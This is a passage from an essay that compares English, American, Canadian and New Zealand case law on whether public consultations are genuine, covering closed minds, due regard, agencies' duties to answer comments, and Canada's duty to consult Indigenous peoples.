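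Bingham offered all this as a defence. The government argued that it had only been copying an existing policy into a new document, so comments on the merits of fracking were irrelevant. Dove readily accepted that the government had no interest in re-examining the policy. He noted that ministers had issued a second statement in support of shale gas on 17 May, a week after the consultation closed and before anyone had evaluated the responses.

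However, Dove held that he could not decide the case on the government's "private intentions" alone and had to ask what a reasonable member of the public would have understood from the published documents. Nothing in the documents excluded the merits of fracking, question 37 plainly invited comments on those merits, and the government had answered objections to fracking in its response. Dove held that the government had a closed mind on the merits it had invited the public to address, had not consulted at a formative stage and had not conscientiously considered what it received. He also held that the government could not lawfully disregard the scientific material after leading the public to believe it was deciding on the merits.

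Stephenson's barrister had conceded that the government could lawfully have told the public that the substance of the paragraph was not up for discussion. Had it done so, ministers with the same fixed opinion would have committed no breach. They acted unlawfully by inviting comments on the substance when they were unwilling to consider them. The second view is therefore connected to the first, because a judge must read the consultation paper to know which matters the decision-maker had to be open-minded about. Authorities can also limit a consultation honestly, but they must admit publicly that they have already decided something.

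The court quashed the paragraph. In May 2019 Dove ruled that the government did not have to run a new consultation (DrillOrDrop, *Court rules against new government consultation on fracking policy*, 2019). The housing secretary, James Brokenshire, confirmed that the rest of the framework still stood (Brokenshire, *Thursday 23rd May 2019*, parliamentary record, 2019).

### Due regard

The Equality Act 2010 imposes a similar duty on public bodies, which must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. As with consultation, a body can meet the duty and still adopt a policy that its critics hate.

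The courts nevertheless describe a state of mind. In *Brown* (2008), a challenge to post office closures under an earlier version of the duty, Lord Justice Aikens held that decision-makers must be aware of the duty, meet it before and while they decide, and exercise it in substance, with rigour and an open mind, rather than just tick boxes. Decision-makers cannot delegate the duty or satisfy it by writing a justification afterwards.

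In *Bracking* (2013), the government had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live in their own homes. The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint about the consultation but quashed the decision for breach of the equality duty. Officials had not told the minister clearly enough that respondents feared many disabled people might no longer be able to live independently. The government reconsidered, again decided to close the fund, and closed it in 2015.

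The duty falls on the person who decides, so claimants can argue about what that person knew. In *Possible (The 10:10 Foundation) v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), a dispute over the government's plan to decarbonise aviation, the government accepted that the plan might affect people differently according to race. An airport campaign group complained that nothing showed ministers had personally known this. The government argued that the claim was unarguable.

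### What courts accept as proof

Judges can't observe a state of mind, so they infer it from four main kinds of evidence:

- **Dates.** An announcement made before officials have analysed the replies suggests that the replies did not matter, as with the shale gas statement of 17 May 2018.
- **Emails and internal papers.** The August 2023 email in *Clifford*, about including a harsher option so that ministers could later claim to have listened, shows how revealing these can be.
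- **Officials' summaries.** A judge can compare the summary with the original responses and see which arguments never reached the decision-maker. This was important in *Kohler*, *Stephenson* and *Bracking*.
- **Witness statements.** Officials explain how they handled the replies and what the decision-maker read.

All four come largely from the body under challenge. In England, public authorities have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court a full and accurate account of how they made the decision. Officials rarely face cross-examination in these cases, so their written statements usually stand unless another document contradicts them.

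A recent case about badger-culling licences did not involve a consultation, but it was decided on the same kind of evidence and shows how much can depend on one statement. In May 2024 Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser and licensing body, granted 26 licences to cull badgers to prevent the spread of disease. Two campaign groups, Wild Justice and the Badger Trust, obtained a briefing note prepared in April for the agency's executive committee. It discussed how refusing the licences might affect relations with farmers and the government, compensation claims, and the agency's staff. The groups argued that these considerations had nothing to do with disease and that the decision-maker had unlawfully relied on them.

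They sued in August 2024. In November 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Wild Justice v Natural England*, witness evidence established that the decision-maker, chief operating officer Oliver Harmar, had neither accessed the note during his decision-making nor discussed its contents in his meetings with the acting director of operations. The groups accepted this, and their factual case collapsed. *High Court Brings Badger Cull Litigation to a Close* (2026), published by Francis Taylor Building, the chambers of the government's barrister, reports that the groups then asked Mr Justice Fordham to declare that the considerations would have been irrelevant if Harmar had taken them into account. The judge refused to answer a hypothetical question.

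The two sides stressed different parts of the result. Natural England (2026) welcomed a ruling that found "no unlawfulness" in its decision-making. Wild Justice emphasised that the agency and the government had conceded that relying on the five considerations would have been unlawful, though Solicitors Journal reports that the concession covered four of them. The agency had at first defended all five as legitimate, but withdrew that argument late in the case.

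The Mayor's Office lost *Kohler* because it couldn't show that the deputy mayor knew of an argument she should have considered. In the badger case, Natural England won because Harmar didn't know of the considerations he was supposed to ignore. Both results follow from a test of what was in the decision-maker's mind. Under that test, officials who read fewer papers are harder to accuse of relying on the wrong ones. The badger case also shows that a document in an authority's files proves little about what the decision-maker thought, even when its subject and date match the decision.

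### The American refusal to look

American law began close to the English position. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In the first *Morgan* case (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence and arguments, although assistants may sift and analyse them. Sedley's ruling on ministers and their advisers is based on much the same idea.

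The court then made the duty very difficult to enforce. In 1938, the court overturned the order because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case, but it added that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes. Lawyers had nonetheless questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted, and in the last *Morgan* case (1941) the court held that this should never have been allowed. It reasoned that a judge would not have to answer such questions about a judgment, and that administrators deserved similar respect. The Secretary had also published a letter criticising one of the court's earlier rulings in the dispute, but the court did not think that strong public views disqualified him.

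The *Morgan* cases involved formal hearings on rates. In *Association of National Advertisers v FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court considered how open an official's mind must be in notice-and-comment rulemaking. Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had spoken publicly against television advertising aimed at young children while his agency was considering restrictions on it. Advertisers asked the courts to remove him from the proceedings. The appeals court refused, saying it would disqualify an official only on a clear and convincing showing of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. It reasoned that making a general rule resembles legislating, and that officials can't make policy well if they may not hold opinions about it or discuss them.

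This American standard and section 25 of the Localism Act protect much the same conduct, but they differ in how much proof a claimant needs when the evidence goes beyond a speech. English judges have found closed minds or neglected responses on the ordinary balance of the evidence, and in *Kohler* they did so because of a gap in the evidence. An American challenger must produce something close to an admission.

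In 2020 the Supreme Court went further in *Little Sisters of the Poor*. Federal agencies had exempted employers with religious or moral objections from a requirement that health plans cover contraception. They put interim rules into effect before taking comments, then issued nearly identical final rules. An appeals court held that the agencies had not shown an open mind. The Supreme Court rejected the open-mind test because it found no basis for it in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agencies had taken the steps the Act required, and the Court held that this was enough. Levin argues that the duty to answer comments, discussed under the third view, helps define what an agency still owes the public after issuing an interim rule.

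American courts make an exception for bad faith. Since *Overton Park* (1971), a challenger who makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour can ask a court to look beyond the record. The census case, *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), is the best-known example of such an inquiry succeeding. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered the extra disclosure too early, but accepted the order because the government had since added internal documents to the record showing that the Secretary of Commerce had wanted the citizenship question from early in his tenure.

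Chief Justice Roberts did not object to the Secretary's early preference. An agency head may arrive with policy ideas, look for support for them and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. The decision failed because the Secretary's stated reason was contrived. The exception therefore covers false explanations, and an official with a fixed opinion can still proceed if the explanation is true.

### Do the two systems catch different shams?

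No court has decided the same consultation under both systems, so any comparison is hypothetical. In some cases the result would probably be the same. If Kohler had commented on an American rule and the agency had ignored such an important argument, he could have complained that the agency never answered it, and the judge would not have needed to know what the deputy mayor read. Talk Fracking could have made a similar complaint in an American court, because the government's published response did not mention its scientific criticism.

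Suppose instead that the Mayor's staff had written a careful public answer to Kohler's point, but the deputy mayor had decided without seeing either one. An English court that learned this could still find that she had not considered the point. An American court would normally look no further than the written answer and presume that she had done her job. The first *Morgan* case would support a complaint in principle, but the last one would prevent Kohler from questioning the deputy mayor to prove it.

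The systems also differ in how evidence of a closed mind reaches the court. The English duty of candour can bring an email like the one in *Clifford* before the judge, and an official like Bingham may describe a closed mind without realising it. American challengers usually have to work from the record the agency compiled, and need evidence of bad faith before they can ask for more. But once an American court allows an inquiry, it can go deeper than an English one usually does, as in the census litigation, where lawyers questioned senior officials under oath.

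So the English and American tests differ in substance as well as wording. English courts can detect that a decision-maker never received an important argument, and sometimes that one had already privately decided, in cases where an American court would not look. That advantage depends on the authority's records and on honest witnesses, and it could shrink if officials learned from these cases to write less down. Neither system can reliably catch the council leaders who read every letter about the library, keep their January decision to themselves and publish a sensible answer to each objection.

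## Third view: judge the answers given to the comments

On the third view, a court should compare what people wrote to a public body with what the body published in reply. The body must answer every important comment, and the judge asks whether each answer addresses the point raised. American courts, unlike English ones, work largely this way.

Suppose a resident objects to closing a library because the last bus to the nearest other library leaves before school ends. The council could reply that a later bus runs, that it will pay for one, or that the saving is worth the inconvenience. If it writes only that the other library is "easily accessible", a judge can compare the letter with the reply and see that the council hasn't dealt with the bus. The judge doesn't need to know which councillors read the letter or when they made up their minds, so the resident doesn't need an internal email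 as evidence.

The duty may also improve decisions. Kochan (2018), in *The Commenting Power*, argues that the duty works as quality control because it forces agencies to think their proposals through. Levin draws on two other scholars to describe the duty's benefits. Weinberg, in *The Right to Be Taken Seriously* (2012), holds that a government should attend to public comments, consider them on their merits and respond. He points out that officials often start with incomplete information and unexamined biases. Daniel Deacon, in *Responding to Alternatives* (2024), adds that written reasons let courts and the public check a decision, and give the people who lose by it the explanation they are owed.

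Deacon thinks these arguments are strongest when a commenter has proposed a specific alternative. In Haringey's council tax consultation, for example, Reverend Nicolson told the council that other authorities were absorbing the funding cut themselves. Under an American-style duty, Haringey would probably have had to explain in its final decision why it would not do the same.

### How judges built the duty

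Section 553 does not mention a duty to answer comments. Judges developed one only in the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies began to make much more of their policy through general rules and the judges reviewing those rules wanted more information. In a 1968 case that Levin quotes, an appeals court said an agency's statement of a rule's basis and purpose should let judges see which major policy issues had come up and why the agency reacted to them as it did.

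Three decisions in the 1970s clarified what agencies must disclose and how they must respond to comments. In *Portland Cement* (1973), a challenge by cement manufacturers, an appeals court required agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposed rule. In *Home Box Office v FCC* (1977), which Kochan quotes, the same court added that an agency must disclose "in detail the thinking that has animated the form of a proposed rule". Both requirements make useful comments possible, because critics can't find mistakes in data or reasoning they haven't seen. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the smoked fish case in which the agency had left vital questions unanswered, another appeals court addressed the agency's duty to answer comments.

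Judges treated the duty as part of arbitrary-and-capricious review. Lienke (2025), in *Every Court Everywhere All at Once*, quotes the leading account of that test, from the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983. An agency normally fails if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence
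- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

An unanswered comment can show that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The agency's action must be both reasonable and reasonably explained, so a sensible rule can fail in court because officials explained it badly.

The duty to answer significant comments was first based on the idea that an agency's silence leaves a gap in its reasoning. The 2015 *Perez* ruling added a second basis by treating the duty as a procedural rule. Under that rule, failing to answer a significant comment is itself a breach, and agencies are expected to answer even when nobody is likely to sue.

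Levin calls the statement in *Perez* a passing remark in a case about another issue, but he thinks it is secure. Several specialised statutes already required agencies to answer comments, and the American Bar Association had wanted the same for the Administrative Procedure Act since 1981. Justice Brett Kavanaugh might doubt it, since as an appeals judge he argued that the *Portland Cement* disclosure rule was based on a misreading of the Act. But four of his usual allies on the Supreme Court have since relied, without reservation, on the duty to respond.

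### Which comments need an answer

An agency may receive hundreds of thousands of comments, so it has to answer only the significant ones. According to Levin, courts readily excuse agencies from answering comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. Under the usual formula, a significant comment must also be relevant, and accepting it must require a change in the rule. In a 1992 case, a mining group complained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not answered comments on how few inactive mines there were. The court thought the number irrelevant because the rule depended on whether water from those mines was likely to be contaminated.

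The second part of the formula works well when a commenter points out a mistake in the agency's reasoning. Levin thinks that in other cases the result depends on how persuasive the judge finds the comment. Deacon suggests asking whether the comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin objects that almost any comment might have, and that officials know their own minds better than a judge does. He would ask instead whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment.

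Deacon's wording would bring back the question that the third view is meant to avoid. Levin's version limits the judge to the documents, but the judge must then assess the merits of the comment, often in a technical field.

A stock sentence is not an adequate answer to a significant comment. In a 2003 case, an agency lost because it had noted only that a letter "mentioned" certain statutes and had not analysed the letter's arguments.

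### One comment before two courts

Two appeals courts disagreed about one comment on a tax regulation. In the United States, a landowner can get a tax deduction for giving a charity a conservation easement, which is a permanent restriction on how the land may be used. Congress required the conservation purpose to last "in perpetuity", so the Treasury had to say what should happen if later events made conservation impossible and a court ended the restriction. Its regulation gave the charity a share of the proceeds when the land was sold.

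Current Federal Tax Developments' *Eleventh Circuit Holds IRS Regulation on Judicial Extinguishment Formula for Conservation Easement* (2021) reports that the Treasury received more than 700 pages of comments on its draft regulations from 90 organisations and individuals. Thirteen of them discussed the proceeds rule. The New York Landmarks Conservancy sent the most detailed comment on the rule, warning that it might have unforeseeable consequences and deter people from donating. The Treasury revised its draft and, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes, stated that it had considered all the comments, but it did not specifically answer the Conservancy's.

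The comment mattered years later to David and Tammy Hewitt, who had donated an easement. Their deed excluded the value of any improvements made after the donation from the calculation of the charity's share. The tax authorities said the regulation did not allow this and refused the deduction. The Hewitts won in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where Lagoa (2021) wrote the opinion in *Hewitt v. Commissioner*. According to Justia's *Hewitt v. Commissioner* (2021), the court held that the Treasury had failed to respond to the Conservancy's significant comment about later improvements. The authorities' reading of the regulation was therefore invalid, because it was arbitrary and capricious and breached procedure.

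In 2022 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reached the opposite conclusion in *Oakbrook*. Levin reports that two of the three judges thought the Conservancy had raised general concerns without addressing the proceeds rule, and had "left Treasury to guess" how the two were connected. The third judge agreed with the Eleventh Circuit on this point but would have ruled against the taxpayer on other grounds. Each ruling binds only the courts in its own region, so the same missing reply could decide a case in Georgia but not in Tennessee.

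A commentator in Tax Notes explained the split as a disagreement about which side has the burden of proof. In *Oakbrook* the taxpayer had to show that the comment was significant and that the Treasury had not dealt with it, while in *Hewitt* the government had to show that the comment was not significant or that its answer was adequate. The commentator saw "a huge dose of second-guessing" by judges in both approaches.

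Levin cannot say which court had the better argument, and the treatise by Kristin Hickman and Richard Pierce, which sets the cases side by side, takes no position either. He finds the vagueness tolerable because many legal standards are just as vague. Still, both courts had the same unanswered letter before them, and they could not tell from the documents how much a commenter must spell out before officials have to reply.

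### The Good Neighbor Plan

The Supreme Court split five to four on the same question in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). In 2015 the EPA lowered the limit on ozone in the air from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Wind carries ozone-forming pollutants across state borders, so the Clean Air Act makes each state control emissions that contribute significantly to its neighbours' failure to meet the standard. In 2022 the EPA proposed a single federal plan, the Good Neighbor Plan, for 23 states whose own plans it considered inadequate or had never received.

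To decide how much each state should cut, the agency estimated the cost of various pollution controls per ton of nitrogen oxides removed. It then looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which extra spending would achieve very little. It applied the same cost level across the covered states, with separate figures for power plants and other industries.

The lawsuit was about whether the knee of the curve would move if some states left the plan. If the EPA had drawn the curve from the factories in the 23 states, the knee might shift when the states with the cheapest available cuts left, and the remaining states might have to cut more or less pollution than before. If the EPA had used national figures for the cost of each technology, the total reduction in pollution would shrink when states left, but the knee would stay where it was.

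Several commenters told the EPA that it was wrong to reject the states' plans. One of them, the Air Stewardship Coalition, added that if the EPA changed its proposed treatment of those plans, it would have to do "a new assessment and modeling of contribution". This was one sentence in a forty-page submission, and according to Lienke the agency received more than 112,000 comments.

The EPA published the final plan in 2023 with a severability provision, under which the plan would continue to apply to the other states if any state dropped out. Courts then suspended the EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans, which temporarily removed those states from the federal plan. Those states accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address. Ohio and others asked the Supreme Court to suspend the plan for the remaining states.

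Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the challengers would probably win. The severability provision showed that the EPA knew of the concern, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". He found that the agency had cited public health and the need for certainty as reasons to continue the plan, but had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. He accepted that a good explanation might exist, but could not find one in the final rule. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say for certain that the analysis would give the same results for a smaller group of states.

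Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, argued that nobody had raised this concern clearly enough. She read the Coalition as complaining that the EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finished rejecting the state ones. The EPA had answered that complaint by explaining that it had to start early to meet a legal deadline. Its response to comments ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

Barrett also thought the rule already contained the explanation Gorsuch wanted. The EPA had based its cost levels on national data for each industry, and had defended that choice to commenters who wanted it to use only figures from the covered states. It used state data later, mainly to check that the plan did not demand more cuts than necessary. Gorsuch replied that some passages in the rule suggested a larger role for state data, and that the government had not made Barrett's argument. Barrett answered that the challengers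 had not developed their own theory until the hearing.

In *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Deacon found Barrett more convincing, though he had not studied the full record. Lienke, who examined it in more detail, agreed with Barrett that no commenter had raised the problem specifically. He compared the case with a 2015 ruling in which an appeals court refused to consider an argument because only two passages in a forty-page comment had hinted at it.

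The EPA gave the missing explanation in spring 2024, after the hearing but before the ruling. It said each state's obligations would be the same whether the plan covered two states or twenty. The majority refused to consider this because the Clean Air Act bars courts from relying on explanations given after a rule is published. An appeals court later sent the rule back so that the EPA could add to the record. But in March 2025, under a new administration, the agency announced that it intended to scrap the plan, which it had once estimated would prevent up to 1,300 premature deaths in 2026.

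### Answering for every possible future

Lienke is less worried about the Good Neighbor Plan than about later rules. If a commenter says a court might strike down part of a rule, the agency might have to explain how every surviving combination of provisions would work. A rule with ten provisions has more than a thousand possible combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million.

Opponents could exploit such a duty. Normally they must persuade a judge that a provision is unlawful. On a broad reading of the *Ohio* ruling, they would only have to show that some judge might find it unlawful and that the agency had not discussed that possibility. Agencies could seldom dismiss the risk of losing in court as far-fetched. Lienke cites a study of major federal rules since 1996, which found that opponents had challenged just over a fifth of them in court and won almost half the time.

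He argues that courts should read the ruling more narrowly, as forbidding only an unsupported claim that the rest of the rule would be unaffected. The majority itself accepted that the EPA did not have to address every possible permutation. Lienke suggests four lawful answers to a commenter who raises the risk of litigation:

1. The agency can say that the remaining parts would still work, and explain why.
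2. It can concede that some parts depend on others. In a 2015 rule on power plants, the EPA said that one of its three measures should not take effect alone, because emissions from coal plants might then rise.
3. It can include a fallback, such as a way to recalculate the limits.
4. It can give reasons for postponing the question until a court actually strikes something down.

An agency that chose the fourth option would come close to the sidestepping that Gorsuch condemned. Lienke sees a difference, because the agency would admit the risk and justify the delay, for example by citing the staff time a full analysis would take. But the majority described only the first option as sufficient. If courts accept the fourth, an agency can satisfy the duty by explaining well why it hasn't answered the question.

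### The price of answering

Even on a narrow reading, the duty to answer comments takes time, and scholars call the resulting slowdown of rulemaking "ossification". Levin reports Wendy Wagner's argument that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with comments to gain a strategic advantage. Officials have reason to answer far more comments than they need to, because a judge may later decide that any one of them was significant. Fortin, in a commentary for food and drug lawyers titled *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, expects the 2024 ruling in that case to make agencies' responses even longer and fill them with hypotheticals.

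Levin still thinks the duty to respond is worth the burden, and that agencies have adapted to it without much resistance. He compares it with a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2011, which would have made agencies discuss every item on a fixed checklist for each rule, even items that nobody cared about in that case. Under the duty to respond, commenters identify the points that need attention.

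The duty to answer comments does less for the individual commenter than one might expect. Levin explains that the agency owes its answer to the public at large. A published response may deal with many letters at once, and often doesn't name the person who raised a point. Someone who never commented can usually rely in court on a point that others made, but a person whose comment the agency ignored probably cannot sue unless the rule also causes them some concrete harm. If one purpose of consultation is to make people feel that officials heard them, this duty serves it only indirectly.

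### Answers written after the decision

A more basic weakness is that an agency's lawyers can write an adequate answer after its leaders have made up their minds. They can work out from the comment which point to cover and from earlier cases how thoroughly to cover it. Everything they write may be true and well supported, even though it played no part in the decision.

The ban on late explanations does not prevent this, because it excludes only the reasons an agency gives after publishing a rule. Officials who decide privately months earlier have plenty of time to compose their answers. The Good Neighbor Plan shows how little an answer may reveal about the decision. Barrett doubted that the EPA would have changed the plan significantly if it had explained itself more fully. If the EPA had included its 2024 explanation in the 2023 rule, the majority would have had much less to object to, but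 the agency would have been no more open to persuasion.

Defenders of the duty can reply that having to write an answer may expose an indefensible decision. If a commenter has found a fatal error, the agency's lawyers cannot answer it honestly. They can tell the agency's leaders to change the rule, or they can ignore the point, evade it or invent a reason. A judge can see that a point went unanswered and can often recognise evasion. Inventing a reason is riskier for the agency than silence, because the agency's own documents may contradict that reason, as happened in the census case.

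Judging a consultation by the agency's answers works best for technical questions, where a comment can prove the agency wrong. It works less well for choices between competing interests, because a competent official can write a respectable answer for either side. For example, an official could defend closing a library because it saves money, or keeping it open because it helps its users.

Levin would probably not count this as a failure. He doubts that courts should demand open minds from officials who make general rules. In his view, the Supreme Court could have defended its *Little Sisters* ruling better by pointing out that the agencies had answered the comments they received. He thinks the public can insist on a reasoned answer that a court can review. Such an answer is not enough for anyone who thinks a consultation is a sham when the comments had no chance of changing the result.

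## Fourth view: judge whether there was a real exchange

The fourth view is that courts should ask whether someone with the authority to discuss the proposal replied to the people affected, heard what they thought of the reply, and was prepared to make changes. The council that decided in January to close its library could still publish a sensible answer to every letter, but it would find it harder to keep up a conversation with the residents.

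Suppose a council officer meets the residents and writes down everything they say about the last bus. They ask whether the council could pay for a later one, and she promises to put the question in her report. Her notes are accurate and the councillors read every word. The residents still don't know whether the council thinks a later bus would cost too much, expects nobody to use it, or has never looked into it. The officer has collected their objections without consulting them, because they can't correct a mistake in the council's answer until they hear it.

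Another round might have helped in Haringey. The council answered Reverend Nicolson's first letter as if he wanted protection for some particular group, and he corrected it. In a real exchange, the council would also have had to answer that correction while he could still reply.

This approach also makes proof easier. A public body writes most of the evidence about its own state of mind, but consultees can testify about a meeting they attended.

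### Canada's duty to consult

When a government plans something that may harm Indigenous peoples' rights, Canadian courts examine whether it had a real exchange with them. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004). In 1961, British Columbia licensed a forestry firm to cut trees on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands that the Haida people have claimed for more than a century. The province later replaced the licence three times and approved its transfer to the company Weyerhaeuser, all without the Haida's consent.

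No court had yet recognised the Haida's title, so the province argued that it had no legal duty to consult them. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, because proving such a claim can take decades, and by then the Haida might find their land "changed and denuded". The judges based the duty on the honour of the Crown, the principle that governments must deal honourably with the peoples who were there when Europeans arrived. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 protects those peoples' existing rights. A government must consult when it knows, or ought to know, that such a right may exist and is considering an action that might harm it.

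How much the government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak or the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues people raise in response. If the claim is strong and the harm would be grave and hard to compensate, it owes what the court called deep consultation. This may include a chance to make submissions, a formal part in decision-making, and written reasons showing how the group's concerns affected the decision.

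Consultation may also reveal a duty to accommodate, which means changing the plan to avoid irreparable harm or reduce the damage. The government need not reach agreement, and a group whose claim is still unproven has no veto. Both sides must act in good faith, though either may bargain hard. The court expected reasonable efforts but did not require perfection.

The province said it consulted the Haida before issuing each cutting permit. The court thought this was too late to satisfy the duty, because planning under the main licence largely determined how much timber the company could cut. As with the formative stage in English law, consultation had to take place while it could still affect the main decision.

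### The officials who took notes

The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. In 2013 its owner applied to almost triple the pipeline's capacity, which would increase tanker traffic at its terminal from about five ships a month to 34. The National Energy Board, the federal regulator, held hearings and recommended approval in May 2016. Federal officials then met Indigenous groups to discuss remaining concerns, and the cabinet approved the project on 29 November.

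Six of those groups challenged the approval in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada*, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2018) quashed it. The consultation had been good in many respects. The groups had received early notice and some funding, several ministers had met them, and officials had not withheld information. The official report had a separate appendix on each group's concerns. The court accepted that Canada had acted in good faith and designed a reasonable process, but found four faults in how officials carried out the last stage:

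1. **They mostly took notes.** Officials told the groups that their job was to listen, understand and report to the decision-makers. Representatives of the Coldwater Indian Band asked what the point was if the cabinet would receive only a summary. The court held that Canada needed to send someone "empowered to do more than take notes".
2. **They treated the Board's findings as settled.** Coldwater wanted a different route because the pipeline would cross the aquifer that supplied its reserve with drinking water. The Board had not considered that route, since the company had withdrawn it. Officials said they could not question this and would pass the concern to the cabinet.
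3. **They thought the cabinet could not add conditions of its own.** The same court had ruled in June 2016 that it could. Canada repeated the mistake in a letter to the Stó:lō, a group of First Nations on the Fraser River, the day before the approval.
4. **They disclosed their assessment late.** The groups learned only in November how severely Canada thought the project would affect them. They had two weeks to comment, and four of the six had already finished their meetings. The cabinet then decided three weeks before its legal deadline.

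The Stó:lō had done much of the government's work by surveying and interviewing more than 200 community members and drawing up 89 recommendations for reducing the harm. One would have required the company to tell a Stó:lō fisheries representative within 12 hours of a failed water quality test. Canada's report mentioned the recommendations but gave no sign that officials had seriously considered any of them, and no reason for leaving them out.

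Canada did offer some accommodation, including a committee of Indigenous representatives to monitor the project and a national plan to protect the oceans. The court called these initiatives "laudable" but gave them little weight, because both were at an early planning stage and could not reduce any harm when the cabinet made its decision. An accommodation counts as evidence that a government listened only if it is definite enough for the other side to see what has changed.

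The court also concluded that Canada had shown "closed-mindedness" about the Board's report. English judges often need an internal email or an official's admission to conclude this. Here the evidence came largely from Canada's own meeting notes. Officials had sent drafts of the notes to the groups for comment, and where the two sides remembered a conversation differently, the final version gave both accounts.

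### What changed the second time

The court did not make Canada start again, and said further consultation could be "brief and efficient" if it concentrated on the faults. Canada resumed the meetings in October 2018, and the cabinet approved the project again in June 2019. Four groups sued, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) dismissed their claims in *Coldwater*.

The most important change was that officials could now discuss solutions. According to Torys' *Federal Court of Appeal upholds approval for the Trans Mountain Expansion Project* (2020), they considered ways to reduce the project's impact and agreed to some of them. The cabinet then amended the project's binding conditions in response to issues the groups had raised, although officials had said in 2016 that it could not. The Board also held a new hearing, because its first environmental assessment had wrongly left out the tankers.

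Canada also changed how it supervised the process. Law Times reports that the government hired a recognised expert in Indigenous matters to oversee the consultation, gave every cabinet member a detailed report, and published that report. Fasken's *Second Round of Consultation Sufficient for Trans Mountain Pipeline to Proceed* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that the process was "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise".

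The amended conditions are the best evidence for that conclusion, because they changed what the company had to do. More than 120 of the 129 groups Canada invited to take part supported the project or did not oppose it, but this figure is less convincing. A group may stay silent because it is satisfied, or because it has run out of money or given up. Each First Nation is also entitled to consultation about its own circumstances, so one group's consent can't make up for a failure to talk to another.

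Canada's conduct had improved by the second case, but it may also have won because the court asked a narrower question. In 2018 the court examined the whole process. In 2020 it asked only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that the renewed consultation had repaired the earlier faults. The judges said they must not form their own view of whether the consultation was adequate and then use that view to uphold or overturn the decision.

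The site Indigenous Watchdog argues that the ruling reduces the duty to consult to a duty to give reasons. It says the court reviewed only the cabinet's assessment of its own work, when it should have looked at what happened in the meetings. The criticism is partly fair, because the judges gave the cabinet considerable leeway, though they also said they would test its reasons against the evidence. The more a court relies on a government's account of a consultation, the closer it comes to the third view, which carries the same risk that officials will make a poor exchange look good on paper.

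The government had also bought the pipeline by then, and the groups argued that it could not have kept an open mind about its own property. The court found no evidence that the cabinet had approved the project because Canada owned it.

According to the summary in the Federal Courts Reports, the groups argued that the cabinet could not approve the project until it had resolved all their concerns, including the aquifer, oil spills and shipping. The court thought this would amount to a veto. Bennett Jones' *Federal Court of Appeal Dismisses Challenge to GIC Approval of Trans Mountain* quotes its view that Indigenous peoples may express "uncompromising opposition" to a project but may not use consultation tactically to block it. The distinction between discussing concerns and resolving them matters most to a group like Coldwater, which could have a full and honest discussion about its drinking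 water and still end up with a pipeline across the aquifer.

### Consultees without constitutional rights

Ordinary consultees can sometimes claim a milder version of this treatment. In *Wellington International Airport v Air New Zealand* (1993), New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered an airport's statutory duty to consult airlines about its charges. The court held that consultation requires more than telling people about a plan, but doesn't require negotiating towards an agreement. The airport could have a working plan in mind, but it had to listen to the airlines and be ready to change the plan or start again.

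In a 1997 guide to consulting Māori, New Zealand's Ministry of Justice similarly advised officials to give feedback both during the consultation and after the decision. Feedback during the consultation lets the people consulted correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted the guide in *Haida Nation*.

The Aarhus Convention, the environmental treaty that the claimant relied on in *Stephenson*, sets rules for decisions on projects such as power stations. Article 6(4) requires countries to let the public take part early, when all options are open. Article 6(8) requires them to take due account of the outcome when they decide. In 2007 the treaty's compliance committee found that Albania had broken these rules over a power station near Vlora. The authorities had approved the site first and mostly sought public participation afterwards. The committee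 held that involving people at later stages could not make up for excluding them from the choice of site.

These rules support only part of the fourth view. Article 6(4) mainly concerns timing, and an authority could arguably satisfy article 6(8) by reading the comments carefully without speaking to anyone. Neither provision gives the public a right to the kind of discussion that Canada owed the Stó:lō.

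That difference makes it harder to justify applying the Canadian approach more widely. Canada's duty rests on constitutional rights and on a history of governments taking control of other peoples' land, and a library user has no comparable claim. Supporters can reply that the Canadian duty grows with what is at stake, much as English courts expect more of a body that plans to take away something people already have. That is a good reason to hold real discussions with disabled people who may lose hundreds of pounds a month, even if most consultations need much less.

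### When thousands of people comment

The fourth view also works best when there are only a few identifiable parties to consult. Canada needed months to repair one stage of its consultation with 129 groups. The US Environmental Protection Agency could not have held a conversation with everyone who commented on its Good Neighbor Plan.

Even on that scale, a public body could preserve some of the exchange by publishing provisional answers to the main objections and allowing a short second round of comments. It could also meet groups that represent the people with most to lose, such as a tenants' association or a disability charity.

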